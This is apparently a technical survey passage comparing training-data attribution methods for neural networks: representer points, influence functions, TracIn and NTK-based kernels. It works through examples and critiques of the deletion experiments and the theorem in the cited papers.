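Influence functions also gave every training image a score of exactly zero for more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images. This is partly because they measured effects on the test loss, which is nearly flat for a confident prediction, while representer points explain the logit.

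### Rankings that depend on the penalty

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found two faults in the method. One is that the explanation depends on λ, which the user chooses. When they explained one CIFAR-10 test image with four values of λ between 0.00001 and 0.1, none of the top three training images for the smallest value appeared in the top three for any other value.

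The factor 1/(2λn) is the same for every training image, so it can't change the ranking. But the penalty also changes the logits, and the weights depend nonlinearly on the logits. Suppose two training 5s, A and B, have logits of 3 and 5, and B is four times as similar to the test image as A. Now suppose a stronger penalty halves both logits.

| | 1 − p for A | 1 − p for B | Relative score of A | Relative score of B |
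|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | 0.047 | 0.007 | **0.047** | 0.027 |
| Strong penalty | 0.182 | 0.076 | 0.182 | **0.303** |

Under the weak penalty, A's weight is seven times B's, so A ranks above B even though B is more similar. Under the strong penalty, A's weight is only 2.4 times B's, and B ranks first. In general, a weak penalty favors the few images that are hardest for the network to classify, while a strong one makes the weights more equal, so the ranking depends more on similarity. The two refitted networks could still have identical predictions for every image.

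### One explanation for a whole class

The second fault, more serious for anyone who wants to explain a single decision, is that representer points can give different inputs the same explanation. Sui and colleagues took four test images that the network had put in the same class, and representer points returned the same three training images for each, in the same order. In a movie-review classifier, two different positive reviews also got the same three training reviews.

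This happens because last-layer features cluster by class. The final layer can only separate classes with a flat boundary, so the earlier layers have to move images of the same class to the same side of it. Training mostly pushes the classes apart and does little to preserve differences within a class. By the last layer, two 5s in different handwriting may have nearly the same activations.

Let μ be the average feature vector of the predicted class, and write a test image's features as φ(x) = μ + δ. Its scores are then

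αᵢφ(xᵢ)·φ(x) = αᵢφ(xᵢ)·μ + αᵢφ(xᵢ)·δ.

The first term is the same for every test image in the class. If the class forms a tight cluster, δ is small and the first term determines the ranking.

For example, suppose two training images have features A = (10, 1) and B = (10, −1), with weights 0.3 and 0.2. The first activation marks the class and the second records a detail of the handwriting. A test image with features (10, 1) gives A a score of 30.3 and B a score of 19.8. A test image with features (10, −1) gives them 29.7 and 20.2. A ranks first both times, even though B has the same features as the second test image.

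This may also be why the same four training images appeared for all 12 misclassified antelopes. Those four images could have been the main cause of the errors, or they could simply have had large weights and ranked high for any test image in that part of the feature space.

### The local Jacobian repair

Sui and colleagues replaced the penalty with an expansion around the trained last layer. Start from the trained vector w and take one small step that raises the loss, to a nearby vector w*. The gradient of the average loss R is close to zero at w, so a first-order expansion around w* gives

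0 ≈ ∇R(w*) + H(w − w*), and therefore w ≈ w* − H⁻¹∇R(w*),

where H is the Hessian for the last layer alone, computed at w*. Because ∇R is an average over the training images, the logit splits into one term for each:

f(x) ≈ Σ (1/n) [w*·φ(x) − ℓ′(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x)].

This explains the original network rather than a refitted one, and it has no λ. The inverse Hessian also reduces the effect of the clustering, because the direction that nearly all images share tends to have high curvature and so contributes less to the kernel. If H is diag(100, 1) in the example above, the first activation contributes 1 to each kernel value instead of 100. A then scores 0.6 and B scores 0 for the first test image, while A scores 0 and B scores 0.4 for the second, so the matching training image now ranks first for each.

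The term w*·φ(x) in this formula is the same for every training image, so it can't affect the ranking. The rest is the last-layer influence kernel from the previous section, evaluated slightly away from the trained parameters. The paper notes the resemblance, and in its image examples the two methods mostly chose the same training images. The repair also removes most of the original decomposition's appeal. The terms that differ between training images add up to only (w − w*)·φ(x), which is tiny because w* is close to w. Almost all of the logit is in the shared term, which the formula divides equally among the training images.

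In the paper's tests, the four test images that had shared one explanation now had different ones, although two still had the same top training image. For one test image, the top three training images did not change when the size of the step varied by a factor of 20.

The measured gains were small. The researchers flipped 20–30% of the labels in several datasets, then used each example's score for itself to choose which examples to check, taking those with the largest scores. After checking 40% of the training set, the repaired method found about 60 more wrong labels than the original in a set of horse and car images, an improvement of 3%, and about 35 more in movie reviews, an improvement of 1%. The experiments show that the new explanations are more varied, but without deletion tests they do not show that the chosen images had more effect on the particular decisions.

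### Word embeddings instead of the last layer

Deletion tests on text classifiers gave stronger evidence against the last layer. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) used *TracIn*, which sums the inner products of two examples' loss gradients over several checkpoints. TracIn works with any subset of the parameters, so the researchers could change the layer and keep everything else the same.

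They blamed the last layer's weakness on a *cancellation effect*. Almost every training example has a sizable gradient in the last layer, but many of these gradients point in opposite directions and cancel, so the parameters barely move even though each example gets a large score. To measure this, they divided the total size of the individual gradient steps by the distance the parameters moved.

Bias parameters were the extreme case. In a small news classifier, 102 of the 21,222 parameters above the embedding layer were biases. Their gradients were larger in total than those of all the other parameters, but the biases moved only a sixth as far as the other parameters did. Leaving the biases out of the scores improved the deletion results.

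In the same network, the average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. Deleting the examples ranked as the strongest opponents using the last layer slightly lowered the prediction for the correct class, when it should have raised it.

The researchers recommended the first layer instead. In a language model, this is the *word embedding* layer, a table with one parameter vector per word. A sentence has a nonzero gradient only for the words it contains, so the kernel is a sum over the words that two sentences share. The kernel still depends on meaning, because each gradient passes back through all the higher layers. For the word "not", the gradient similarity was 0.34 between "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", but −0.05 between "I do not like him" and a sentence that used "not only", where "not" doesn't negate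 anything.

For the main tests, they fine-tuned language models on 50,000 examples, deleted between 10 and 100 of them, and retrained ten times for each deletion. The table shows the average change in the prediction for the correct class after deleting proponents and after deleting opponents. A good method should have a large negative number for proponents and a large positive one for opponents.

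| Method | Toxic comments, BERT | News topics, BERT | Toxic comments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, word embeddings | −0.100 / 0.149 | −0.166 / 0.130 | −0.030 / 0.033 |
| TracIn, last layer | −0.013 / 0.023 | −0.021 / 0.028 | 0.001 / 0.003 |
| Representer points | −0.008 / 0.021 | −0.016 / 0.028 | −0.004 / 0.012 |
| Influence functions, last layer | −0.008 / 0.014 | −0.018 / 0.033 | −0.011 / 0.023 |
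| TracIn with word overlap as the kernel | −0.067 / 0.063 | −0.090 / 0.072 | −0.001 / 0.006 |

With BERT, a language model from 2018, the embedding layer's effects were roughly four to twelve times as large as those of the last-layer methods. Its lead was much less certain with RoBERTa, a later model, because the standard deviations were between 0.014 and 0.027, about as large as most of the differences.

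The method in the last row keeps TracIn's loss derivatives but replaces the last-layer kernel with TF-IDF, a simple measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. With BERT, TF-IDF did far better than the last-layer kernel on both tasks, so the last-layer kernel was a large part of the problem. TF-IDF failed on a third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where a single "not" can reverse the answer. The embedding layer still did well on that task, where deleting 60 examples chosen with a variant of it had more effect than deleting 5,000 chosen with the last layer.

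The rankings also had the fault that Sui and colleagues had found. One training comment was among the 20 strongest proponents or opponents for 39 of 40 test comments. On average, 49 of the last layer's top 100 examples were also in the top 100 by loss derivative alone, and only 22 were in the top 100 by similarity.

A final experiment tested whether deleting training examples could correct 40 misclassified comments, all of them borderline cases. Deleting 50 opponents chosen with word embeddings and retraining fixed a mistake 73% of the time, compared with 33% for opponents chosen with last-layer influence functions. Retraining without deleting anything fixed a mistake 30% of the time, so the last-layer explanations were almost useless for this purpose.

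### Fine-tuned language models in 2025

The case against the last layer has held up only in part, and the case for the first layer has weakened. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, repeated the comparison with newer and larger language models, including Mistral 7B. They added wrong labels to eight language tasks, fine-tuned each model, and scored every training example by its effect on a whole validation set. They then removed the worst-scoring 30% of examples and retrained.

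A layer's cancellation had little or no correlation with how well its scores worked, although the embedding layer did have the least cancellation, as the 2022 paper had claimed. The best layers were usually attention layers in the early or middle part of the network, with some exceptions for RoBERTa. When the researchers averaged the scores over the validation examples, the last layer was generally the worst choice. On Mistral 7B, the best layers gave 10–15% higher accuracy than the worst. For the smallest Llama model, removing examples by any layer's scores did no better than removing them at random.

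The last layer's results improved when voting replaced averaging. For each validation example that the model classified correctly, the training example with the worst score received the most votes, the next worst received slightly fewer, and so on. On Mistral 7B, this moved last-layer TracIn from 12th place to a tie for first. Voting ignores the size of the scores, so a few very large ones cannot dominate the total. The improvement suggests that the last layer already contained useful information about wrong labels.

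The success of representer points at cleaning datasets does not show that they can explain single decisions. Someone cleaning a dataset needs one ranking for the whole set, so it matters little if every test example in a class produces the same list. When explaining a single decision, this repetition is the main fault, and there are no other test examples whose results could be combined.

Representer points also seem to need a trained network. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* found that on randomly initialized models, representer points scored close to random, while TRAK's scores still carried some information.

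### Where the last layer is still useful

Short computation time is still a good reason to use the last layer, especially for influence functions. For the small news classifier, Yeh and colleagues needed 0.002 seconds per training example to prepare influence functions for the last layer's 440 parameters, and 3.52 seconds for the second layer's 6,400 parameters.

The mathematics is also simpler because, with fixed features and an L2 penalty, the training problem is strictly convex. It therefore has a single solution, and its Hessian always has an inverse. Since the logit is an exact sum over training images, so is its derivative with respect to each pixel. The 2018 paper used this to split a map of the important pixels into one map per training image.

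Tsai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, extended the decomposition to other penalties. One of them is the *L1 penalty*, λ Σ|wⱼ|, which sets many of the parameters to exactly zero. Wherever wⱼ is not zero, the derivative of the penalty is λ times the sign of wⱼ, so the zero-gradient condition is

(1/n) Σ ℓ′(xᵢ)φⱼ(xᵢ) + λ sign(wⱼ) = 0.

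Multiplying by |wⱼ| turns sign(wⱼ) into wⱼ, and solving for it gives

wⱼ = Σ αᵢ|wⱼ|φⱼ(xᵢ), with αᵢ = −ℓ′(xᵢ)/(λn).

The matching kernel is Σⱼ |wⱼ|φⱼ(x)φⱼ(z), which weights each activation by the size of its parameter. Unlike the ordinary last-layer kernel, it leaves out activations whose final-layer parameter is zero. If the w = (1, 0) in the earlier example came from an L1 fit, the two kernel values would change from 26 and 2 to 1 and 2.

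The same paper applies the idea to recommender systems that predict ratings from a low-rank matrix of users and items. It splits a predicted rating into contributions from other users' ratings of the same item or from the same user's ratings of other items. For neural recommenders, it treats the networks that encode users and items as fixed, much as the representer point method does with the layers below the last one.

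The last-layer kernel fits best when the layers before the last are fixed. Developers often freeze a pretrained network and train only a new final layer. All the trainable parameters are then in that layer, so the last-layer kernel is the full NTK, and deleting a training example and retraining cannot change the features. Yeh and colleagues limited their criticism to networks in which every layer is trained, and noted that it may not apply to this case.

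## Five kernels compared by deleting training examples

Representer points combine the last-layer kernel with one set of weights, so either part could cause a poor result. Tsai and colleagues (2023) tested the two parts separately. They computed five kernels and three sets of weights for small networks, then deleted training examples and retrained. They split a score into a weight and a kernel because of the theorem mentioned earlier, which needs a correction.

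### What the axioms require

The three training images from the first worked example illustrate the axioms. A is a 5 with weight 0.5, while B and C are 1s with weights −0.5 and −1. The table gives each image's score when one of the three is the test input.

| Training image | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | −2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | −2.5 | 2 |
| C | −2 | 4 | −4 |

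The scores don't have to be symmetric. For example, A lowers B's logit by 2, while B raises A's logit by 2. The *symmetric cycle* axiom is weaker than symmetry and requires only that the scores around a loop have the same product in both directions. From A to B to C and back to A, the product is (−2) × 2 × (−2) = 8. In the other direction, it is 1 × 4 × 2 = 8. The products are equal because each contains every weight once and every kernel value once.

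Of the other four conditions, only the determinant condition, which the paper calls *irreducibility*, causes trouble. For any set of training images, a table like the one above must have a determinant of at least zero.

To show that scores meeting the axioms must have the weight-times-kernel form, the proof recovers the weights by comparing scores in opposite directions. Because the kernel is symmetric, it cancels out:

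(score of i for j) / (score of j for i) = αᵢ/αⱼ.

In the table, C's score for A is −2 times A's score for C, which matches the ratio of their weights, −1 to 0.5. The cycle axiom ensures that every route between two images gives the same ratio. Dividing each image's scores by its weight then gives a symmetric function, which irreducibility is supposed to make a valid kernel.

### A problem with negative weights

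The determinant of a table with a single entry is that entry, so for one training image, irreducibility requires αᵢK(xᵢ, xᵢ) ≥ 0. Since K(xᵢ, xᵢ) is a squared length, the weight αᵢ can't be negative unless the feature vector is zero. B and C break this rule, with self-scores of −2.5 and −4. In a two-class network, every training image of a 1 lowers its own logit for "5", so about half the training set breaks the rule.

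The paper's appendix doesn't resolve this. Tsai and colleagues cite Mercer's theorem to show that weight-times-kernel scores meet the determinant condition, but that theorem is about kernels. The determinant of the score table equals the determinant of the kernel table multiplied by all the weights. For A and B, the kernel table has determinant 9 and the weights multiply to −0.25, so the score table has determinant −2.25.

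The other half of the proof has a related gap. It constructs the kernel using the absolute value of each image's kernel value with itself, which makes that value positive but can change the score. Suppose two training images each have a score of 1 for themselves, the first has a score of 1 for the second, and the second has a score of −1 for the first. The determinants are 1, 1 and 2, and the other axioms hold too. The ratio of the scores gives the images weights of opposite sign, say 1 and −1. The second image would then need a kernel value of −1 with itself, but a valid kernel can't have a negative value there. The proof changes this value to 1, which makes the image's score for itself −1 instead of 1.

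The theorem as stated fails in both directions once weights can be negative. Weight-times-kernel scores still meet the other four axioms whatever the signs of the weights. The sign problem disappears if one explains the loss on the test image instead of its logit. Multiplying each feature vector by the loss derivative ℓ′ for its image then gives a valid kernel and a weight of 1 for every example. The weight-times-kernel form is best seen as a convenient family of methods that includes several existing ones. The experiments don't depend on the theorem.

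### Three ways to compute the weights

Since most networks can't meet the efficiency condition exactly, Tsai and colleagues look for the kernel machine f̂ whose predictions come closest to the network's. It minimizes

(1/n) Σ L(f̂(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖f̂‖²,

where f is the trained network and ‖f̂‖ is the length of the kernel machine's parameter vector. At the minimum, the weights are

αᵢ = −(1/(λn)) · ∂L(f̂(xᵢ), f(xᵢ))/∂f̂(xᵢ).

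They call this weight the *surrogate derivative*, because f̂ stands in for the network. With the last-layer kernel, it gives representer points.

Different weights can give the same function f̂. If the training set contains two identical images, for example, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same f̂ as weights of 10 and −9. This happens whenever some feature vectors are linear combinations of others, as they must be when there are more training examples than features. The paper proves that all these sets of weights produce the same predictions, and uses the set given by the formula. The individual scores, and so the explanation, depend on which set is used.

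The *target derivative* avoids fitting a second model. It uses the network's own loss at the end of training:

αᵢ = −∂L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)/∂f(xᵢ),

where yᵢ is the label. This is the familiar 1 − p for a 5 and −p for a 1. The paper justifies it as an approximation to the surrogate derivative, on the grounds that f̂ is close to f and f is close to the labels. But the surrogate derivative depends on the small gap between f̂ and f, while the target derivative depends on the small gap between f and the labels. Two gaps can both be small without being proportional to each other, so the two weights can rank the training examples quite differently.

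The tracked weight adds up the loss derivatives during training:

αᵢ = −Σₜ (ηₜ/|Bₜ|) · ∂L(fₜ₋₁(xᵢ), yᵢ)/∂fₜ₋₁(xᵢ).

The sum covers the training steps t whose batch includes example i. ηₜ is the learning rate, |Bₜ| is the number of examples in the batch, and fₜ₋₁ is the network just before the step. As shown earlier, these weights are exact when the kernel stays fixed. For the experiments, the researchers recorded the network's own derivatives and assumed that a single kernel could represent all of its training.

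This assumption holds less well for their text classifiers, which they trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter separately. Under Adam, an example's contribution to a step isn't the learning rate times its gradient, so the formula doesn't describe how training changed those networks.

### Why the derivative fades

The loss derivative shrinks quickly as the network fits a training example better. For a well-fitted 5, raising the logit by one divides 1 − p by almost e, or about 2.7. Suppose we check two training 5s, an easy one (A) and a harder one (B), at five moments during training.

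| Moment | Logit of A | 1 − p for A | Logit of B | 1 − p for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | −1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.007 | 2 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.047 |
| Total | | 0.65 | | 1.67 |

At the end of training, B's weight is 19 times A's, but over all of training it is only 2.6 times as large. Most of A's effect on the network came early, when the network was learning what an ordinary 5 looks like, and the final derivative barely reflects this. An explanation based on the final derivative will therefore favor the few images that are still hard for the network, even when the network recognized the test image by its resemblance to easy ones.

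### The experiment

Tsai and colleagues used four two-class tasks. The image classifiers separated handwritten 1s from 5s (the MNIST dataset) and airplanes from automobiles (CIFAR-10). The text classifiers separated toxic from non-toxic comments (Toxicity) and world news from sports news (AGnews). Each class had about 6,000 training examples, or 5,000 for CIFAR-10. All the classifiers were small *convolutional networks*, which apply the same local pattern detectors across an image or a sentence. Average test accuracy was 98% on MNIST, 92% on CIFAR-10, 80% on Toxicity and 93% on AGnews.

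They trained 50 networks from different random starts for each image task and 200 for each text task. For each network, they ran the deletion test described earlier on ten random test examples, removing up to 10% of the training set. The image experiments alone required more than 11,000 retrainings, which took around four days on four graphics processors.

The results are deletion scores, so larger is better. Several exceed 1, so they can't be changes in probability and are presumably changes in the logit. All five kernels in the table use tracked weights, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

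| Kernel | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 3.44 ± 0.46 | 2.26 ± 0.13 | 1.34 ± 0.22 | 2.14 ± 0.27 |
| Initial NTK | 3.18 ± 0.46 | 1.35 ± 0.20 | 0.63 ± 0.22 | 1.81 ± 0.27 |
| Middle NTK | 3.63 ± 0.49 | 2.67 ± 0.19 | 1.90 ± 0.23 | 2.54 ± 0.28 |
| Final NTK | 3.52 ± 0.48 | 3.26 ± 0.19 | 2.08 ± 0.23 | 2.56 ± 0.27 |
| Influence | 3.66 ± 0.49 | 3.46 ± 0.19 | 0.42 ± 0.20* | 0.92 ± 0.26* |
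| Random deletion | −0.50 ± 0.16 | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.15 ± 0.19 | 0.19 ± 0.26 |

\* Computed for the last layer's parameters only.

On MNIST, the intervals for all five kernels overlap, so this task doesn't help in choosing between them. Even the initial NTK, computed from an untrained network, scores 3.18. Handwritten 1s and 5s are so easy to separate that almost any reasonable similarity measure, combined with good weights, can identify examples worth deleting.

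The result is much clearer on CIFAR-10. With the weights held fixed, the NTK improves from 1.35 at the start of training to 2.67 halfway through and 3.26 at the end. The last-layer kernel, also taken from the finished network, scores 1.00 lower than the final NTK, a difference far outside the margin of error. The earlier layers evidently contain information about which airplanes and automobiles matter for a decision.

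The influence kernel's lead over the final NTK is less certain. The difference on CIFAR-10 is 0.20, with a margin of error of about 0.27 if we treat the two results as independent. Both methods used the same test examples and networks, so averaging the per-example differences would give a more sensitive comparison, but the paper doesn't report this. The intervals could also be somewhat too narrow, since they appear to count ten test examples from one network as ten independent observations.

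### Checkpoints for the kernel, a record for the weights

Tsai and colleagues conclude from these results that computing kernels doesn't require checkpoints. The NTK results support this, since the final NTK matched or beat the middle NTK on every task. But every kernel in the table used weights recorded during training, which can't be computed from the finished network alone.

The next table compares three levels of access. *TracInCP* applies TracIn to the test logit, so it sums the product of the target derivative and the NTK over the saved checkpoints.

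| Available information | Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished network | Final NTK, target derivative | 2.41 ± 0.30 | 2.81 ± 0.20 | 1.10 ± 0.21 | 1.88 ± 0.27 |
| Finished network and recorded derivatives | Final NTK, tracked weights | 3.52 ± 0.48 | 3.26 ± 0.19 | 2.08 ± 0.23 | 2.56 ± 0.27 |
| Seven checkpoints | TracInCP | 4.20 ± 0.52 | 2.84 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.23 | 2.18 ± 0.27 |

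Tracked weights improved the final NTK on all four tasks, by 0.45 to 1.11. The surrogate derivative did worst, at 1.88 on MNIST and 2.27 on CIFAR-10. The researchers didn't compute it for text, where fitting the kernel machine would have required storing about 19 billion numbers.

For images, the choice of weights mattered more than the choice between the two best kernels. Switching from target derivatives to tracked weights raised the MNIST score by 1.11 with the final NTK and by 1.10 with the influence kernel. On CIFAR-10 the gains were 0.45 and 0.44. Replacing the final NTK with the influence kernel added about 0.15 on MNIST and 0.20 on CIFAR-10 with either choice of weights.

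The benefit of using checkpoints depends on the alternative. On MNIST, TracInCP beat the version that needs only the finished network by 1.79, but on CIFAR-10 the two were equal. TracInCP did worse than tracked weights and the final NTK on CIFAR-10 and Toxicity, and probably on AGnews. It had the highest average on MNIST, but the intervals overlap. TracInCP also falls outside the theorem and doesn't meet the axioms, because a sum of several weight-times-kernel products usually can't be written as a single product.

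TracInCP is also a flawed test of whether earlier kernels are useful, because its seven checkpoints include the random starting network, where the loss derivatives are largest. In the example above, the first moment supplies 77% of A's total weight, and TracInCP would multiply that share by the initial NTK, which was the worst kernel on CIFAR-10. A fairer test, which the paper doesn't include, would multiply each checkpoint's kernel by the weights recorded around that time and compare the sum with the final NTK multiplied by the same total weights.

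*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a more selective system, which keeps three checkpoints from points where the validation loss has dropped substantially. This avoids both the noisy gradients at the start of training and the flat loss at the end. In their 2022 work on word embeddings, Yeh and colleagues called summing over past checkpoints a crucial part of TracIn. Two of them, Yeh and Ravikumar, later wrote the 2023 paper with Tsai.

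Recording the weights takes much less computation than saving checkpoints for TracInCP. Training computes the loss derivatives anyway, so the record can be one running total per example, which is about 12,000 numbers for the digit classifier. Seven copies of a small network take little storage, but TracInCP requires a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint, seven times as many as the final NTK. The record also works for test inputs chosen after training. *In-Run Data Shapley*, a method that scores examples during a single training run, requires its validation data in advance, as *Traceprop* (2026) points out. *Traceprop* presents a more detailed record, which stores a compressed gradient for each example as training proceeds.

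Many people who want an explanation have neither a record nor checkpoints. Researchers sometimes use TracIn then too, with only the final checkpoint. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) both do this in their experiments, and the latter gives computational cost as the reason. In this form, TracIn ranks training examples for a given test input by the final NTK times the target derivative, up to a change of sign. The 2023 results for MNIST suggest that this version can be much weaker than TracIn with several checkpoints, so a poor score for it is weak evidence about the full method.

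### Weights that need no record

Using the gradient of the log-odds may avoid the fading derivatives without recording anything. The gradient of the usual loss is the gradient of the negative log-odds multiplied by 1 − p, a factor that fades. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops this factor and uses the gradient of the log-odds. In a two-class network, this would give every 5 in the training set a weight of 1 and every 1 a weight of −1.

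They tested the change on language models, which make one prediction for each *token* (a word or part of a word) in a document. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest for a set of facts, retrained the model, and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. When they dropped the factor, the fall at the largest removal rose from 8% to 40% for TRAK, from 7% to 23% for the plain inner product of gradients, and from 30% to 46% for an approximate influence function. The scores for the last two methods also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, but this had little effect on that benchmark.

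These results support the view that the final derivative is often the weak part of a score, while gradients from the finished model are still informative. They don't show whether constant weights are as good as tracked ones, because Tsai and colleagues did not include constant weights in their comparison. A constant weight treats easy and hard examples alike, whereas the tracked weight of B in the example above is 2.6 times that of A.

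### The text results

The influence kernel did best on average for images but very badly for text. On Toxicity, its score of 0.42 was barely distinguishable from the 0.15 for random deletion. The researchers suggest that it did badly on text because they computed it for the last layer only, and they cite the 2022 finding that the last layer is a poor guide for text.

Their results show that this can't be the whole explanation. The plain last-layer kernel scored 1.34 on Toxicity and 2.14 on AGnews, while the influence kernel scored 0.42 and 0.92. Both kernels used the same layer of the same networks, with the same tracked weights, and they differ only in the inverse Hessian, so including it removed more than half of the score on each dataset.

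One possible cause is the way the Hessian was inverted. The experiment used a public program that estimates the effect of the inverse from random samples of the data, with a damping of 0.01. Estimating makes sense for a network with a million parameters, but the last layer of these text classifiers has only 50 inputs, so a computer can invert its Hessian exactly in an instant. Repeating the experiment with the exact inverse would show whether the estimate was at fault.

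The inverse Hessian could also lower the score even if the calculation is accurate. Like the repair by Sui and colleagues, it shrinks the direction that nearly all examples in a class share, which makes the ranking more specific to the test input. But the deletion test removes hundreds of examples at once, and removing examples that all push in the shared direction might change the prediction more than removing examples with more specific effects. The image results don't help decide between these explanations, because the researchers computed the influence kernel there for all layers, not for the last layer alone.

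In the text experiments, representer points scored only 0.37 on Toxicity and 0.86 on AGnews. Keeping the last-layer kernel but using tracked weights raised the scores to 1.34 and 2.14, so much of the weakness on text came from the surrogate-derivative weights. The kernel also matters, because the final NTK scored higher still, at 2.08 and 2.56, although the intervals on AGnews overlap slightly.

The NTK's advantage on text fits the earlier evidence for word embeddings, since the embedding layer contains more than 90% of these networks' parameters. But a layer with most of the parameters doesn't necessarily contribute most of the kernel, and most embedding parameters belong to words that don't appear in both of the sentences being compared. Finding where the improvement came from would require separate scores for each layer.

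### How far the results extend

These were small networks with two classes and at most three convolutional layers, trained from scratch on about 12,000 examples. Park and colleagues found a similar advantage for gradients from all layers over last-layer features using the LDS, but their method differs in other ways too. The tracked-weight results are harder to extend to large language models, which may be trained on most of their text only once. The sum for each prediction would then have a single term, which would depend heavily on when the text appeared in training.

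The deletion score also tests only part of an explanation. The smallest deletion was 2% of the training set, or about 240 examples for most of the tasks, while a person reading an explanation might look at five. A kernel could be good at finding a large group of examples that lower a prediction without ranking the most important ones first. The published scores cover only examples with negative effects, although someone asking why a network made a decision is usually more interested in the examples that supported it. The researchers also counted retrainings for deleting the most positive examples, but they don't report those results.

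Random variation in training is also a concern in any test of this kind. Vary and colleagues compared it with the effect of choosing different random halves of the training data. For a larger CIFAR-10 network, the variance between repeated runs on the same half was 3.43 times the variance between halves. For a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, the ratio was 0.19.

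A deletion score is an average of changes, so this noise widens its interval without biasing the average. The 500 test cases per image task in the 2023 experiment are therefore a strength, although the intervals on MNIST are still too wide to separate the kernels. The noise does lower the LDS. With one run per subset and a ratio of 3.43, an ordinary correlation shrinks to just under half its true value.

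Later experiments provide only indirect evidence about the checkpoint claim. When Vitel and Chhabra removed harmful examples from language-model training sets, scores computed at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss worked better than scores from the last epoch. One set of parameters may therefore be enough, but it need not be the final one, especially if the model has started to overfit.

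Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with four billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents could have taught it each fact. In a task about made-up functions, standard TracIn and the plain inner product of gradients each found fewer than 35% of the right documents. After the researchers dropped the 1 − p factor and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, both methods found nearly all the right documents, even when the training set included misleading ones that resembled the question. Following the training trajectory gave no visible advantage in this task, but both methods were close to perfect, which left little room for one. The test measures whether a method finds the source of a fact, which is a narrower question than how a classifier's prediction would change without particular examples.

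## Kernel models that imitate a trained network

Tsai and colleagues judged kernels by deleting training examples and retraining. A test that needs less compute is to build a simple model from each kernel and check how closely it imitates the network. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to image and text classifiers, and takes the score of each training example from the simple model.

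### A linear model on similarities

The simple model, or *surrogate*, describes an input x by its kernel values with all N training examples. Its logit for class c is

F_c(x) = Σ W_cᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b_c,

where the sum runs over the training examples. The researchers computed the kernel at the network's final parameters, then fitted W and b to the labels of the network's own training set. The score of example i for class c is W_cᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b_c/N. The second term only shares out the intercept, so it can't affect the ranking.

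These scores sum exactly to the surrogate's logit, not the network's. One of the paper's test photographs shows a horse in front of a trailer. The network classified it as a horse and the surrogate as a truck, so the surrogate's scores explain a decision the network didn't make.

### Making the kernel affordable

The full NTK, with a 10 × 10 matrix for every pair of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, would take 250 billion numbers. The *trace NTK* adds up the diagonal of each matrix,

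Σ_c g_c(x)·g_c(z),

where g_c is the gradient of the logit for class c. This leaves one number per pair, or 2.5 billion in all, but each image still needs ten gradients.

The *pseudo-NTK* needs only one, because it adds up the logits before differentiating:

(1/C) · (Σ_c g_c(x)) · (Σ_c g_c(z)), where C is the number of classes.

The product now mixes gradients from different classes. Suppose x has gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two classes, while z has (0, 1) and (1, 0). The trace NTK is 0 + 0 = 0, but the pseudo-NTK is ½ · (1, 1)·(1, 1) = 1, so the two images are similar under the pseudo-NTK.

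Earlier work justified the pseudo-NTK for wide networks with random parameters, which is weak support for using it after training. The pseudo-NTK is also built from the gradient of the sum of the logits, which is an odd choice because adding the same number to every logit changes the sum but not the probabilities. The gradient with respect to the earlier layers' parameters depends on the final layer only through the sum of the class weight vectors. Plain gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss never changes this vector sum, because the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits add up to zero. If the vector sum is small, the pseudo-NTK is close to the last-layer kernel. This may be why Engel and colleagues were surprised to find that the two kernels often picked the same training images.

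Random projection, which TRAK also uses, saves time and memory by replacing each gradient with 10,240 random combinations of its entries, which approximately preserve inner products. On one A100 graphics processor, the trace NTK for ResNet18, a standard image network, took 389 hours to compute, the projected trace NTK 1.12 hours, and the projected pseudo-NTK 7.4 minutes. For BERT, the times were 1,200 hours, 22 minutes, and 12 minutes. The researchers recommend the projected trace NTK when there are few classes, because its values stay close to those of the full trace NTK.

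The last ingredient is *cosine normalization*, which divides each kernel value by the lengths of the two feature vectors. Every image then has a similarity of 1 with itself, and a training image with a very long gradient no longer dominates. Dividing by a training image's length has the same effect as changing that image's weight, so a surrogate with freely fitted weights could undo it. The surrogate can't undo the division by the test image's length, which rescales all of that image's kernel values and so changes the surrogate's confidence.

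### How closely the surrogates follow the network

Engel and colleagues ranked the test examples by the probability that each model gives to the correct class, then compared the two rankings using *Kendall's τ*. This is the number of pairs of examples that the two models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A τ of 0.776 means that the models put about 89% of pairs in the same order.

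They also measured shared errors. Of the test examples that at least one model misclassified, this is the fraction that both put in the same wrong class. The table gives both measures for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and for BERT on COLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The multi-layer embedding kernel compares activations from many layers and uses no gradients.

| Kernel | ResNet18, τ | ResNet18, shared errors | BERT, τ | BERT, shared errors |
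|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | **0.776** | 0.75 | **0.809** | 0.67 |
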